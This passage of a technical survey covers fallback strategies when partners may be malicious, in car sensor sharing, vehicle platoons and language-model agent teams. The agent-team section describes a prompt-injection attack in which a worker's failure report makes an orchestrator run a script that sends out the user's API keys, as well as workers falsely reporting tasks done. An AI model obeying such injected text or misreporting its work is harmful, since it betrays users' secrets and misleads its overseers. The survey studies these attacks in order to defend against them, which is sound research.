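Cars that share sensor data can detect objects hidden from their own sensors, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. In the systems considered here, each car converts its laser scan into a feature map, a grid of numbers that summarises its surroundings. It sends this map to nearby cars, which combine it with their own maps to detect objects. An attacker can make small, calculated changes to its map so that the receiving car misses objects or detects them in the wrong place.

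The self-sufficient mode is easy to build here, because the car can always look for objects in its own feature map alone. This also gives it something to check its partners against. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, have the car detect objects twice, once alone and once with one partner's map added. For every object that the car finds alone, it calculates a loss:

loss = max(confidence alone − confidence with partner, 0) + (1 − overlap of the two boxes)

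Suppose that without its partner's map, the car is 90% confident it has detected another vehicle. If adding the map lowers this to 30% and shifts the box so that its overlap with the original box is 0.5, the loss is 1.1. If the confidence instead rises to 95% and the overlap is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. The car averages these losses for each class of object.

A second test measures how unusual the partner map's effect on the car's combined feature map is, compared with the effects of honest partners' maps. For each test, the car calculates a p-value from past results with honest partners. It removes the partner if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. Against a medium-strength attack, MADE caught 96% of malicious partners and removed 7% of honest ones. Against a weaker attack, it caught only 59%, though that attack also did less harm.

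Checking partners one at a time takes longer as their number grows. In *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the car splits its partners into two groups and adds each group's maps to its own. If the result agrees well enough with what the car detects alone, the car accepts the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group again, until it has isolated the malicious partners or found enough honest ones. The threshold for agreement adjusts to the scores of groups that the car has recently accepted or rejected, so the designer need not know in advance how many partners are malicious.

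The table compares both methods with a car that uses only its own sensors. The scores are average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. V2X-Sim is a set of simulated scenes, and DAIR-V2X contains recordings from real roads. The two V2X-Sim rows come from different detection systems, so their scores can be compared only within a row.

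| Test | All partners honest | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Own sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADE, V2X-Sim | 61.8 | 36.4 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| MADE, DAIR-V2X | 65.0 | 36.6 | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| CP-uniGuard, V2X-Sim | 81.8 | 44.2 | 80.4 | 64.1 |

In every row, an undefended car under attack does far worse than a car that ignores its partners. The attacked car would clearly do better by switching to its own sensors, even though it would lose everything honest partners contribute.

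With several partners, though, the car can do better by removing only the malicious one. In the simulated scenes that Zhao and colleagues used, the car scored 49.6 alone, 57.4 with one honest partner, 59.8 with two and 61.8 with three. Removing one of three honest partners by mistake loses about two points, while relying only on the car's own sensors loses about 12. When all three partners were malicious and coordinated their attack, MADE missed some of them and the car scored 44.0, which is lower than the 49.6 it scored alone.

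The recordings from real roads include only one partner, a roadside sensor. Removing it leaves the car with only its own sensors, so no method that works by removing partners should be expected to beat 59.4 under attack. The main concern is then how often the car removes an honest partner. Without an attack, MADE scored 60.6 instead of 65.0, so its false alarms removed about four fifths of the benefit of cooperation. Its first test alone scored 64.9 without an attack and 58.5 with one. With a single partner, using only that test seems the better choice unless attacks are very common.

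Hu and colleagues also tested CP-uniGuard on DAIR-V2X and reported a score of 58.3 under attack, close to what they call an upper bound of 59.4. But that bound matches the score Zhao and colleagues got after removing the only partner. Both groups also report the same score for an undefended car, which suggests that their set-ups are the same. If so, the defended car scored slightly lower than it would have alone, and almost seven points lower than with an honest partner.

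### What the car cannot check

A partner's data is most useful where the car cannot see, which is also where it is hardest to check. MADE's first test only considers objects that the car detects on its own, so a partner can add a hidden pedestrian without raising suspicion, but a malicious one can add a nonexistent car in the same way. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness, since malicious partners may pass its check by agreeing on a false object in the car's blind spot. They propose tracking objects over several frames, because an invented object may not move plausibly.

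These methods also assume that the car's own sensors work. If mud covers the laser scanner, honest partners will disagree with the car, and the car may remove them when it most needs their data. Hu and colleagues suggest that the car should first check its own sensors, for instance by comparing the laser scanner's data with a camera's.

The checks also take time. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, checking a group of five took 1.71 seconds on a computer with four graphics cards. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 50 metres in that time. Checking the five one by one was slightly faster, at 1.55 seconds, so splitting them into groups should save time only in larger networks. The car could use only its own detections until it has checked a partner's data, but by then the data would be out of date.

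### Vehicle platoons and time headway

In a platoon, several vehicles automatically follow each other at short distances. The self-sufficient mode, adaptive cruise control (ACC), measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead with the car's own sensors, usually radar. The cooperative mode, cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), also uses radio messages from other vehicles, for instance about how hard they are accelerating or braking.

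Engineers often measure the gap as a time headway, the time a car needs, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 100 km/h, a headway of 0.5 seconds is a gap of 13.9 metres. How short the headway can be depends partly on string stability, which means that disturbances do not grow as they pass down the line. In a line without string stability, where every car varies its speed 10% more than the car ahead, the seventh follower varies its speed almost twice as much as the leader.

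Radio messages help because they arrive early. A car's engine and brakes take time to respond to a command, and radar can detect a change only after the car ahead has started to slow down or speed up. With CACC, the car ahead can send its command by radio, so the car behind can respond at the same time.

Segata, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, in *On the Progressive Introduction of Heterogeneous CACC Capabilities*, give the equations for several controllers and simulate them with a lag of 0.5 seconds between command and response. They use a headway of 1.2 seconds for ACC. One of their cooperative controllers, designed by Ploeg and colleagues, uses 0.5 seconds and follows the rule

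H × (rate of change of u) = −u + 0.2e + 0.7ė + u_ahead.

Here H is the headway, u is the acceleration that the controller commands, and u_ahead is the command the car receives by radio from the vehicle ahead. The gap error e is the actual gap minus the wanted gap, and ė is its rate of change. If the message arrives instantly, a disturbance with frequency ω shrinks by a factor of √(1 + H²ω²) from one car to the next, so any headway is string stable. The equations also give the minimum headway when the message is late or missing:

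| What the controller uses | Minimum headway for string stability |
|---|---|
| Radar and an instant message | None |
| Radar and a message that is 0.1 s late | 0.61 s |
| Radar and a perfect estimate of the acceleration of the car ahead | 1.37 s |
| Radar only, with the term u_ahead left out | 3.16 s |
| Radar only, with Segata and colleagues' ACC controller | 1.0 s |

These figures assume radar without delays or errors, so real systems need somewhat longer headways. A cooperative policy with its messages removed can still be a poor self-sufficient mode. Without the message, Ploeg's controller needs three times the headway of a controller designed for radar alone. ADMAC's agent with all its weights at zero may also be a poor self-sufficient mode.

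Ploeg and colleagues designed a degraded mode between CACC and ACC. When messages stop arriving, the car predicts the acceleration of the vehicle ahead and uses that in place of the message. If the prediction were perfect, the minimum headway in the calculation above would fall from 3.16 to 1.37 seconds. Whether this is better than ACC depends on the ACC controller. One study of jamming found that its ACC controller needed a headway of 2.2 seconds.

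ACC uses much more road per car. If a lane is full of 4-metre cars travelling at 100 km/h, about 5,600 cars an hour can pass with a headway of 0.5 seconds and about 2,700 with 1.2 seconds. Switching to the self-sufficient mode would cut the lane's capacity by about half.

### What makes a car change mode

The simplest trigger for a fallback is a missing message, but radio links often fail only briefly. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann warn that declaring a link failed can be premature, and propose that a platoon reduce its performance in proportion to the communication errors. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* offers a way to do this by deriving a sufficient headway for string stability from the probability that a message arrives, which a car can measure while driving. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* similarly calculates a safe distance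 in real time from whatever sensor data is available.

Both approaches handle an unreliable link better than a dishonest teammate. The headway calculation assumes that every message that arrives is accurate, so it would allow the shortest gap with a saboteur whose messages always arrived.

The car has to compare messages with its own measurements to catch a saboteur. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) describes an earlier system that does this. It estimates how the vehicle ahead should behave and switches to ACC if that vehicle behaves differently from what it reports. The check still works after the switch because the radar can still measure the vehicle ahead. It is less useful for messages from the leader of a long platoon, because most followers cannot measure the leader directly.

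### Attacks on platoons

Van der Heijden and colleagues simulated a platoon of eight cars with one malicious follower. Digital signatures did not help, because the attacker was a legitimate member with valid keys. The attacker could jam all radio messages or send false data about its own position, speed or acceleration. The researchers tested three controllers: one that keeps a fixed distance in metres, Ploeg's controller with its degraded mode, and a consensus controller that uses data from every car in the platoon.

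| Attack | Fixed distance | Ploeg | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Crashes, with a window of at least 2 seconds for the attacker | Copes well, but some crashes | Crashes only if jamming starts late in the leader's acceleration |
| False position | No crashes | No crashes | Crashes at 2 to 9 m/s |
| False speed | Crashes | No crashes | No crashes |
| False acceleration | Fails almost completely | Fails almost completely | Tolerates large errors |

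A false value is mostly dangerous when the controller uses it directly. Of the three controllers, only the consensus controller uses reported positions, and it was the only one that crashed when the attacker falsified them. Ploeg's controller handles missing messages fairly well because it has a mode for that case. But when a false acceleration arrives on time, the controller stays in cooperative mode, and the car behind the attacker may speed up towards it.

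A larger gap usually made crashes less severe, but it could also shift them to cars further back. In one jamming case with a 20-metre gap, the car behind the attacker avoided a collision, but the next car then ran into it.

These results are close to a worst case. The simulated jamming blocked every message, and the false values were extreme, such as an acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times that of a falling object. Van der Heijden and colleagues expect simple plausibility checks to catch most such attacks. An attacker that falsified several values consistently would be harder to detect, and the researchers left that case for future work.

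For a long period of jamming, they recommend switching from the degraded mode to ACC after a while, because errors in the predicted acceleration grow over time. But they also warn that switching automatically to ACC, which an earlier study used against jamming, does not always prevent a crash.

### Switching while the gap is short

A car that switches from CACC to ACC loses its early warning immediately but is still just as close to the vehicle ahead. At 100 km/h, it is following at 13.9 metres, while the ACC headway of 1.2 seconds requires 33.3 metres. Until the gap has grown by 19.4 metres, the car is using the self-sufficient mode in a situation the mode was not designed for. The hazard is greater with a controller that keeps a fixed distance of 5 metres, because if the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the car brakes equally hard 0.18 seconds later, it uses up the whole gap.

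We can use the ACC controller of Segata and colleagues to calculate how long the dangerous period lasts. If we ignore engine and brake lag, the missing distance shrinks by about 10% per second, so half of it remains after 7 seconds and a tenth after 23 seconds. The car starts by braking fairly gently, at 1.6 m/s².

The effect is much larger for a whole platoon. If all seven followers switch at once, each has to open its own gap while the car ahead is also slowing down. The last car has to fall back 136 metres in total, and at one point it travels about 27 km/h slower than the leader. Traffic behind the platoon may not expect this. Opening the gaps more slowly would avoid the sharp drop in speed, but the cars would stay too close together for longer. Segata and colleagues cite a warning, from a study of rear-end collisions after communication failures, against introducing CACC too early without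 proper fallback procedures.

*Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* proposes smoothing the change between modes by mixing their controllers' outputs with gradually changing weights, similar to how ADMAC combines scores. Gradual mixing makes sense when the radio link is fading, but a car that detects another vehicle sending false data should stop using that vehicle's data at once. It can still make the change less abrupt by using its own estimate of the vehicle's acceleration while it opens the gap.

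The cars also have to agree on the change. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that if only some cars switched, the platoon would contain a mixture of controllers. Jamming makes agreement difficult because it blocks the messages the cars would use to coordinate. A practical rule would therefore have to let each car switch safely on its own, whatever the others do.

A platoon could also avoid having to switch by using several independent radio networks, such as a direct link between cars and a mobile phone network, or by adding visible-light signals. An attacker would then have to jam all of them at once to force the platoon into ACC. This also protects against ordinary radio failures, but not against a malicious member of the platoon, which can send the same false acceleration over every network.

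A designer can also avoid most of the hazard by keeping longer gaps in the cooperative mode. With a headway of 1.0 seconds, the cars would already be close to the distance ACC needs, and a switch would require little braking. But the lane could then carry only about 3,100 cars an hour, not much more than the 2,700 under ACC, so the platoon would give up most of the capacity it gained from cooperating.

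## Teams of language-model agents: replanning or working alone

A car that stops using its partners' messages still has its own radar, but a language-model agent may have no similar fallback, because teams often divide their tools and data among the members. In a common design, an orchestrator model splits the user's task into subtasks and assigns each to a worker, such as an agent that browses the web or one that runs code. The orchestrator is then the agent that may need a fallback, and any worker may be the unreliable teammate.

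The orchestrator needs a worker to carry out its subtask, supply data for later subtasks, and explain any failure. Once it distrusts a worker, the orchestrator can give the subtask to another worker, change the plan, give the worker's messages less weight, or leave the whole task to a single agent.

### How a failure report can take over the plan

The worker's explanation of a failure is a weak point, because a language model reads data and instructions in the same stream of text. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe a malicious coding worker that reports that its subtask has failed and tells the orchestrator to run a script. The orchestrator adds the script to the plan, and the script sends the user's API keys, which work like passwords for online services, to an outside address. The attacker uses the fallback itself, since the orchestrator asks for a new plan only because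 the worker reported a failure.

Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, has no defence against this. Its orchestrator reads each worker's reply, picks the next worker and writes that worker's instructions. When progress stalls, the orchestrator makes a new plan.

ControlValve adds two checks to the same orchestrator. Before the task starts, it works out which workers may act in which order and writes rules for the instructions each worker may receive. It then blocks any call that violates the order or the rules, and it can choose a different worker only if the original order allows it. This also blocks legitimate changes of plan. For example, if the team turns out to need a figure from a web page halfway through the task, it cannot add a web browser that the original order did not include.

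Rules written in advance to allow for every possible failure would permit almost anything. Rewriting them after each reply would be no safer, because a malicious worker could influence the new rules.

### Replanning from a fixed list of reasons

Kaer lets the plan change during the task but limits what a worker can tell the planner, the language model that writes the plan. It works as follows:

1. **Plan.** The user chooses which capabilities the task may use, such as reading files or running code. The planner writes a short sequence of subtasks. Each has one worker, an instruction, a set of permitted capabilities, and any outputs it needs from earlier subtasks.
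2. **Check.** The orchestrator accepts the plan only if the workers offer the capabilities they are to use, the user has permitted them, and each output goes only to workers allowed to receive it. Later subtasks must also use every output except the last.
3. **Run.** A gateway between the workers and their tools blocks any call outside the current subtask's capabilities.
4. **Report.** A worker that cannot finish picks one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". Nothing else it writes reaches the planner.
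5. **Repair.** The planner can run the subtask again, change its instruction, change its capabilities, give it to another worker, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. It cannot alter completed subtasks.
6. **Check again.** The orchestrator applies the repair to a copy of the plan and repeats the policy check. If the repair needs a capability the user has not permitted, it asks the user. After a fixed number of failures, it ends the task without a result.

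In the earlier example, the malicious worker could still report that some data was missing, but it could not name a script to run. The planner would choose where to get the data. A worker can report any combination of the 12 reasons on the list, which allows only about 4,000 different reports, while a free-text report could contain an entire program.

### Tests against Magentic-One and ControlValve

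Mallick and colleagues built a set of 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that appears only after work starts. In one, the team has to report a company's quarterly revenue, but the figure is only on a web page for investors. They combined these tasks with 14 attacks, and the attacker was always the worker that reads files. On each model, each system had 70 runs with honest workers and 820 with the attacker.

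| Tasks completed with honest workers / attacks blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3% / 75.7% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 51.4% / 72.3% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |

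Kaer blocked the most attacks on every model, though on DeepSeek V4 Pro it blocked barely more than ControlValve and completed fewer tasks. Magentic-One completed by far the most tasks with honest workers but blocked by far the fewest attacks. Suppose a successful attack does as much harm as ten completed tasks do good. If we ignore tasks completed during attacks, Kaer is a better choice than Magentic-One on GPT-5.6 Sol once about 4.5% of tasks involve a malicious worker.

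Comparison with the free-text version shows that the fixed list matters. With free-text reports, roughly twice as many attacks got through on both GPT-5.6 models when the malicious worker always reported failure as when it always reported success. With the fixed list, reporting failure was the attacker's least effective approach on all three models.

The list also prevents workers from passing on useful information. A worker that learns where a missing figure is can report only that it did not find the information, so the planner has to guess the location. Kaer reliably solved the same eight of the 14 tasks on both GPT-5.6 models, and most of the other six required such details.

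ControlValve was better than Kaer at stopping some direct attacks. On GPT-5.6 Sol, attempts to lock a database succeeded in 5% of runs against ControlValve and 20% against Kaer. In Kaer, a malicious worker can report success and hide in its output an instruction that the next worker may follow. But ControlValve does not check for missing steps. Attacks that got the orchestrator to leave out a needed worker succeeded in 80% of runs against ControlValve and never against Kaer.

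An attack counted as blocked if the attacker missed its goal, even if the user's task also failed. The results therefore do not measure how often Kaer finishes a task when one of its workers is malicious.

### Failures that no worker reports

Kaer makes a new plan only when a subtask fails. A malicious worker can avoid triggering a new plan by skipping its work and replying "Done", which succeeded in 34% of runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. This attack never worked against Magentic-One on the same model, because Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply.

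Mallick and colleagues therefore added a check in which a language model compares each output with the subtask's instruction. If the output falls short, the check relabels the success as a failure and picks a reason from the same list. A malicious worker could try to influence the check through its output, but at most it could get the output accepted or trigger a failure reason that it could have reported itself.

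When the malicious worker always claimed success, the check raised the share of attacks blocked on GPT-5.6 Sol from 86.6% to 96.8%, with little change in the tasks honest workers completed. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose workers often reported success after making mistakes, completed tasks rose from 29 to 38 out of 70, so the check seems worth having even if no worker is malicious.

A worker can also report a failure that never happened. On GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers that claimed to lack a capability got the planner to move a subtask to the worker they wanted in 23% of attempts. To see other workers' outputs, a malicious worker could also claim that its inputs were missing or contradictory. The policy check limits which outputs the worker can receive, and each false report uses some of the task's failure allowance.

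The planner has access to how often the current subtask has failed and which repairs it has tried. But it has no running estimate of each worker's reliability of the kind that the belief b provides in the Joint-or-Solo game. The rules don't stop it from replacing a worker on one subtask and assigning the same worker to a later one.

Replacing a worker also does not undo its earlier actions. The planner can add a subtask to recalculate a suspicious result, but replacing the worker does not restore a file it deleted. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of language-model teams and found far less research on recovery than on how attacks spread. False information can remain in shared memory after its source is gone, and agents created by a compromised agent may inherit its permissions.

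### How team structure affects the damage

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one faulty member harms six kinds of team. They either rewrote the member's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The teams used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date.

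| Team structure | Drop in performance with one faulty member |
|---|---|
| Each member passes work to the next | 23.7% |
| Members discuss the work as equals | 10.5% |
| Members discuss the work under a leader or judge | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the small drop in the last row to a leader that sees several versions of the same work. An orchestrator that gives each subtask to only one worker, as Kaer does, leads its team but has no second version to compare, so its result may be closer to the first row's. The comparison is also uneven, because one of the two teams in each of the first two rows did only programming, the task that errors hurt most.

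Teams can often repair the damage done by a faulty member without removing it. In a team with an analyst, a coder and a tester, a faulty coder reduced the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. Huang and colleagues then told every member to challenge the others' work and added an inspector to correct their messages, which raised the share solved to 75.0%. But the team now depends on the inspector, which can change every message. Language-model reviewers can also be easy to fool. In one example, all six teams accepted faulty code after someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected.

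The teams scored about five points higher than a single agent when their members were reliable, but with a faulty member they often did no better and sometimes did worse. An agent in these tests would therefore have lost little by working alone.

### When the best member does better alone

Some teams do worse than their best member even when everyone is honest. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* also tested teams of four models on difficult questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The teams' scores were 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member's. For example, if that member answered 80% of questions correctly alone, the team would answer between 47% and 75% correctly.

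The teams did worse than the expert alone, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. Seeking consensus had protected the teams from a saboteur, but here it hurt their performance, and larger teams did worse. An orchestrator with a self-contained question and a known expert can therefore ask the expert alone and lose nothing. However, the researchers identified the best model for each question from the results, which an orchestrator doesn't have when it chooses which model to ask.

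Teams also tend to use more computation than a single agent, which can make teamwork look more useful than it is. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. Each had the same total allowance of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes as it thinks. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, in which agents debate, averaged 38.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the averages were 42.7% and 42.0%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning.

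Tran and Kiela explain this result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising C in messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on M.

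Real models make imperfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a chain of agents did better. This matters for an agent that starts working alone after reading a saboteur's messages, because the false text may still be in its context. The experiment tested random words rather than deliberate lies, but removing the suspect messages before starting again is a sensible precaution.

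### When the agent cannot work alone

The theorem also assumes that the single agent has all the team's information. If a teammate holds private records, its messages can contain information the agent lacks.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used mazes to test how well agents perform when they depend on a teammate. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent worked alone with both partial maps. Most of the 32 models did much worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. In one failure, one agent gave positions as row then column, and its copy read them as column then row.

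The agent may do best to get its partner's map, if it can, and plan the route alone. Without that map, half the maze stays hidden from the agent, however well it reasons. Davidson and colleagues tested only honest partners. With a dishonest one, the agent would still have to check the map it received.

Tools and permissions create a stricter limit. If only one worker can access a customer database, Kaer cannot give a subtask that needs it to another worker. A designer could avoid this by giving a single agent every tool, but anyone who took control of that agent would have all the team's permissions. A second worker with the same limited access would be a safer backup, unless the same attack affected both.

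### Giving a suspect less influence

When several agents answer the same question, an agent can reduce a suspected teammate's influence without excluding that teammate, much as ADMAC's learned policies give less weight to doubtful messages. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers from others, but only those it scores below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The agents repeat this for several rounds.

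An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence each sender reports, so a saboteur can defeat it by claiming to be certain. In one test, four honest agents using GPT-5.6 Sol were grouped with three saboteurs to work on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The honest agents solved every problem when working alone. After consulting the group, they solved 10% with CP-WBFT and 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus.

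Even with the better method, these strong agents would have done better to ignore everyone. Weaker agents had more to gain. In a test with small open models and one saboteur, the weaker honest agents improved from 43% to 60% on a set of mathematics problems, and the stronger ones from 68% to 71%. Consulting the group also took many more model calls. Seven agents needed 91 calls for six rounds of discussion, while an agent working alone needed one.

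The method's guarantee requires enough connections between the agents and at most F unreliable neighbours for each agent. Any answer an agent keeps then scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This sets a minimum score, but a convincing wrong answer can still pass. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

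*Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, which limits an agent's influence by controlling which other agents read its answers. An agent's score rises if others give the same answer, and if it reaches that answer again when it restarts from the first part of its own reasoning. Answers then pass only from higher-scoring agents to lower-scoring ones, and each agent reads at most two. A low-scoring saboteur can still read other agents' answers, but few or no agents read its answers.

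SAGE also copies useful guidance from one agent's role instructions into the others'. The model that rewrites the instructions receives none of the agents' answers, so a saboteur cannot use its answer to insert text into the instructions. The saboteur could still affect which agent's guidance SAGE copies.

Quamar and colleagues tested SAGE with three of nine agents corrupted, each sending a fixed wrong answer and insisting it was correct. SAGE did better than SelfOrg, a similar method, on all five sets of questions, by up to 5.8 percentage points. However, the saboteurs did not adapt to the scoring rule, and agreement is easy to fake. If three saboteurs give the same wrong answer, each has an agreement score of 3/9. If the six honest agents are split evenly among three other answers, each scores only 2/9. The saboteurs then rank highest unless the restart test lowers their scores, and the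 honest agents receive their answer.

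## How much performance switching gives up, and whether one robust policy loses less

An agent that switches to a fallback can lose points in several ways, and a better trigger recovers only some of those points. We can measure the loss as regret, the gap between the agent's score and the score of an informed agent, which knows the teammate's type from the start and plays the best response to it.

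The regret can come from delayed detection, false alarms, saboteurs the agent never detects, and the switch itself, as when cars have to brake to widen the gaps between them.

Even the informed agent earns less with a saboteur than with a reliable teammate. This further loss is the difference between what the agent can earn with a reliable teammate and what it earns with the fallback, so no switching rule can avoid it.

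### The losses over 100 rounds

Suppose the Joint-or-Solo game lasts 100 rounds and there is a 90% chance that the teammate is reliable. The agent plays Joint for five rounds. If the teammate fails in three or more of them, the agent plays Solo for the rest of the game. Otherwise it plays Joint to the end.

| Average total payoff | Reliable teammate | Saboteur | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | 950 | 400 | 895 |
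| Five-round test | 949.4 | 382.6 | 892.7 |
| Always Joint | 950 | 100 | 865 |
| Always Solo | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The test loses only about 2.3 points compared with the informed agent:

| Source of loss | Chance | Points lost when it happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 10% | 15 | 1.50 |
| False alarm | 0.10% | 522.5 | 0.54 |
| Missed saboteur | 0.09% | 285 | 0.24 |

Most of the loss comes from the delay, because the agent relies on every saboteur for five rounds. Misjudging a teammate does much more harm each time, but it is very rare. A reliable teammate fails the test about once in 860 games, and a saboteur passes it about once in 117.

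The unavoidable loss is far larger, at 55 points. The informed agent would earn 950 points if every teammate were reliable, but a 10% chance of a saboteur lowers this to 895. A designer may therefore gain more from a better fallback than from a better trigger. If Solo yielded 5 points a round instead of 4, an agent using the test would earn 9.5 more points, while perfect detection would add only 2.3.

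These figures apply only to a saboteur that does not adapt. The rule stops checking after round five, so it would never catch a teammate that helped until then and sabotaged later.

### When a test is worth having

The agent can reduce the delay by switching as soon as the third failure occurs. A saboteur usually fails three times in a row, so this lowers the total loss from 2.3 to 1.8 points. By contrast, an agent that judged the teammate on the first round alone would lose 27.8 points, mostly through false alarms, almost as much as the 30 it would lose by always playing Joint. A longer test produces fewer errors but adds delay, and seven rounds with a limit of four failures would lose almost exactly as much as the five-round test.

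Switching policies carries no penalty in this game. If each switch carried a 20-point penalty, the test would lose another 2.0 points per game on average, because the agent switches in about one game in ten. The penalty would then be the largest source of regret, but the test would still beat always playing Joint until the penalty reached about 275 points.

The test scores higher than always playing Joint if more than about one teammate in 470 is a saboteur, and higher than always playing Solo unless more than 97% are, so using it doesn't require an accurate estimate of how common saboteurs are. The delay lasts five rounds however long the game is, so the test loses more per round in shorter games. In a ten-round game, it scores 0.15 points a round less than the informed agent, which is over six times the per-round gap in the 100-round game.

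### What a policy that never switches must achieve

A robust policy does reasonably well with many kinds of teammate, so the agent can follow it throughout. Suppose the game had a third action that relied only partly on the teammate and averaged 9 points with a reliable teammate and 4 with a saboteur. An agent that always played it would earn 850 points over 100 rounds, less than if it always played Joint. It would give up half a point a round with every reliable teammate, which adds up to a far larger loss than the test causes.

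If the third action instead yielded 9.3 and 6, always playing it would earn 897 points. Even an informed agent would earn less if it could choose only between Joint and Solo, because the third action reduces a loss that no switching rule could avoid. A robust policy can therefore outperform switching if it gives up very little with a good teammate and does better than the fallback with a bad one.

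Such a policy also works very well as a fallback. An agent that ran the five-round test and then switched to the third action instead of Solo would earn about 912 points. After a false alarm, it would lose only 0.2 points a round.

### Training a team to depend less on messages

Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, developed a way to find robust policies for teams that may lose communication. They start from a joint policy, which chooses actions for all members together on the basis of what each one reports. To measure how far the policy relies on communication, they use total correlation:

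C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ).

Here Xᵢ is the sequence of situations member i encounters and actions it takes, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If the members act independently, their separate entropies add up to the joint entropy, so C is zero. C is higher if one member's behaviour carries information about another's.

Suppose two robots must take different valleys. They could toss a coin and agree by radio on who goes where. Each robot's route is then unpredictable, but one coin determines both, so C is ln 2, about 0.69. If the first robot always takes the upper valley and the second always takes the lower one, C is zero and they don't need the radio.

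When communication fails, each robot uses what Karabag and colleagues call imaginary play. It simulates its teammate's movements from the last known position, using the agreed policy and a model of the environment. It then chooses a joint action for itself and the imaginary teammate, and carries out its own part. They prove that

success without messages ≥ success with messages − √(1 − e⁻ᶜ).

The bound is conservative. In the coin-toss example, it allows the success rate to drop by 71 percentage points, but the real drop would be 50 points because the robots' separate coin tosses would match half the time. Even with C = 0.01, the bound allows a drop of 10 points, so it gives a strong guarantee only when members are almost independent.

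The bound holds even if the timing of the failure depends on the robots' movements, for instance when a mountain blocks the signal. If communication fails independently at each step with probability q, qC replaces C and the guarantee becomes stronger.

Karabag and colleagues train a policy with low dependence by maximising the success rate minus penalties for long routes and high total correlation. They penalise an upper bound on total correlation because total correlation itself has no convenient formula. Their method finds a local optimum, so a better policy might exist.

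In the main experiment, two robots had to reach targets on a 5-by-5 grid without colliding. A baseline policy, trained only to succeed when the robots could communicate, sent both through the lower valley, where they took turns. The low-dependence policy sent one through the upper valley, although that route ran beside dangerous water.

| Success rate | With communication | Without communication |
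|---|---|---|
| Baseline, two robots | 99% | 82% |
| Low dependence, two robots | 97% | 97% |

Karabag and colleagues round the baseline's loss to 20%. They give inconsistent figures for how much the training reduced total correlation: a fall to one fifth in the abstract and a fall of three orders of magnitude in the results. The change of route explains the robots' success whichever figure is right.

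With three robots and no communication, the baseline succeeded 17% of the time and the low-dependence policy 70%. The low-dependence robots always moved anticlockwise around the edge, a convention they could follow without communicating.

In the two-robot task, low dependence is the better choice if the chance of losing all communication is above about 12%. When only some messages are lost, the baseline is more competitive. Its success rate began to fall significantly only when more than 40% of steps had no communication.

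Low dependence on a teammate also reduces the performance lost by switching later. If an agent using the baseline wrongly stops listening to an honest teammate, the team's success rate falls by 17 points. With the low-dependence policy, the same false alarm has no measurable effect, so the agent can use a much more sensitive trigger for switching.

The guarantee covers missing messages but not sabotage, because it assumes that the teammate keeps following its part of the agreed policy. A hostile robot could drive into the other's valley. The method is also hard to scale because it plans over every combination of situations and actions. The two-robot problem had 15,625 variables, and a third robot on the same grid would bring that to almost two million.

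### Training for the worst mix of partners

Villin and colleagues train one policy against an unfavourable mix of partners. Their minimax-Bayes method starts with equal weights on all the training partners and, as the agent improves, shifts weight towards the partners with which the agent currently performs worst. Performance can be measured by payoff, which leads to the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, or by regret relative to the best response to each partner.

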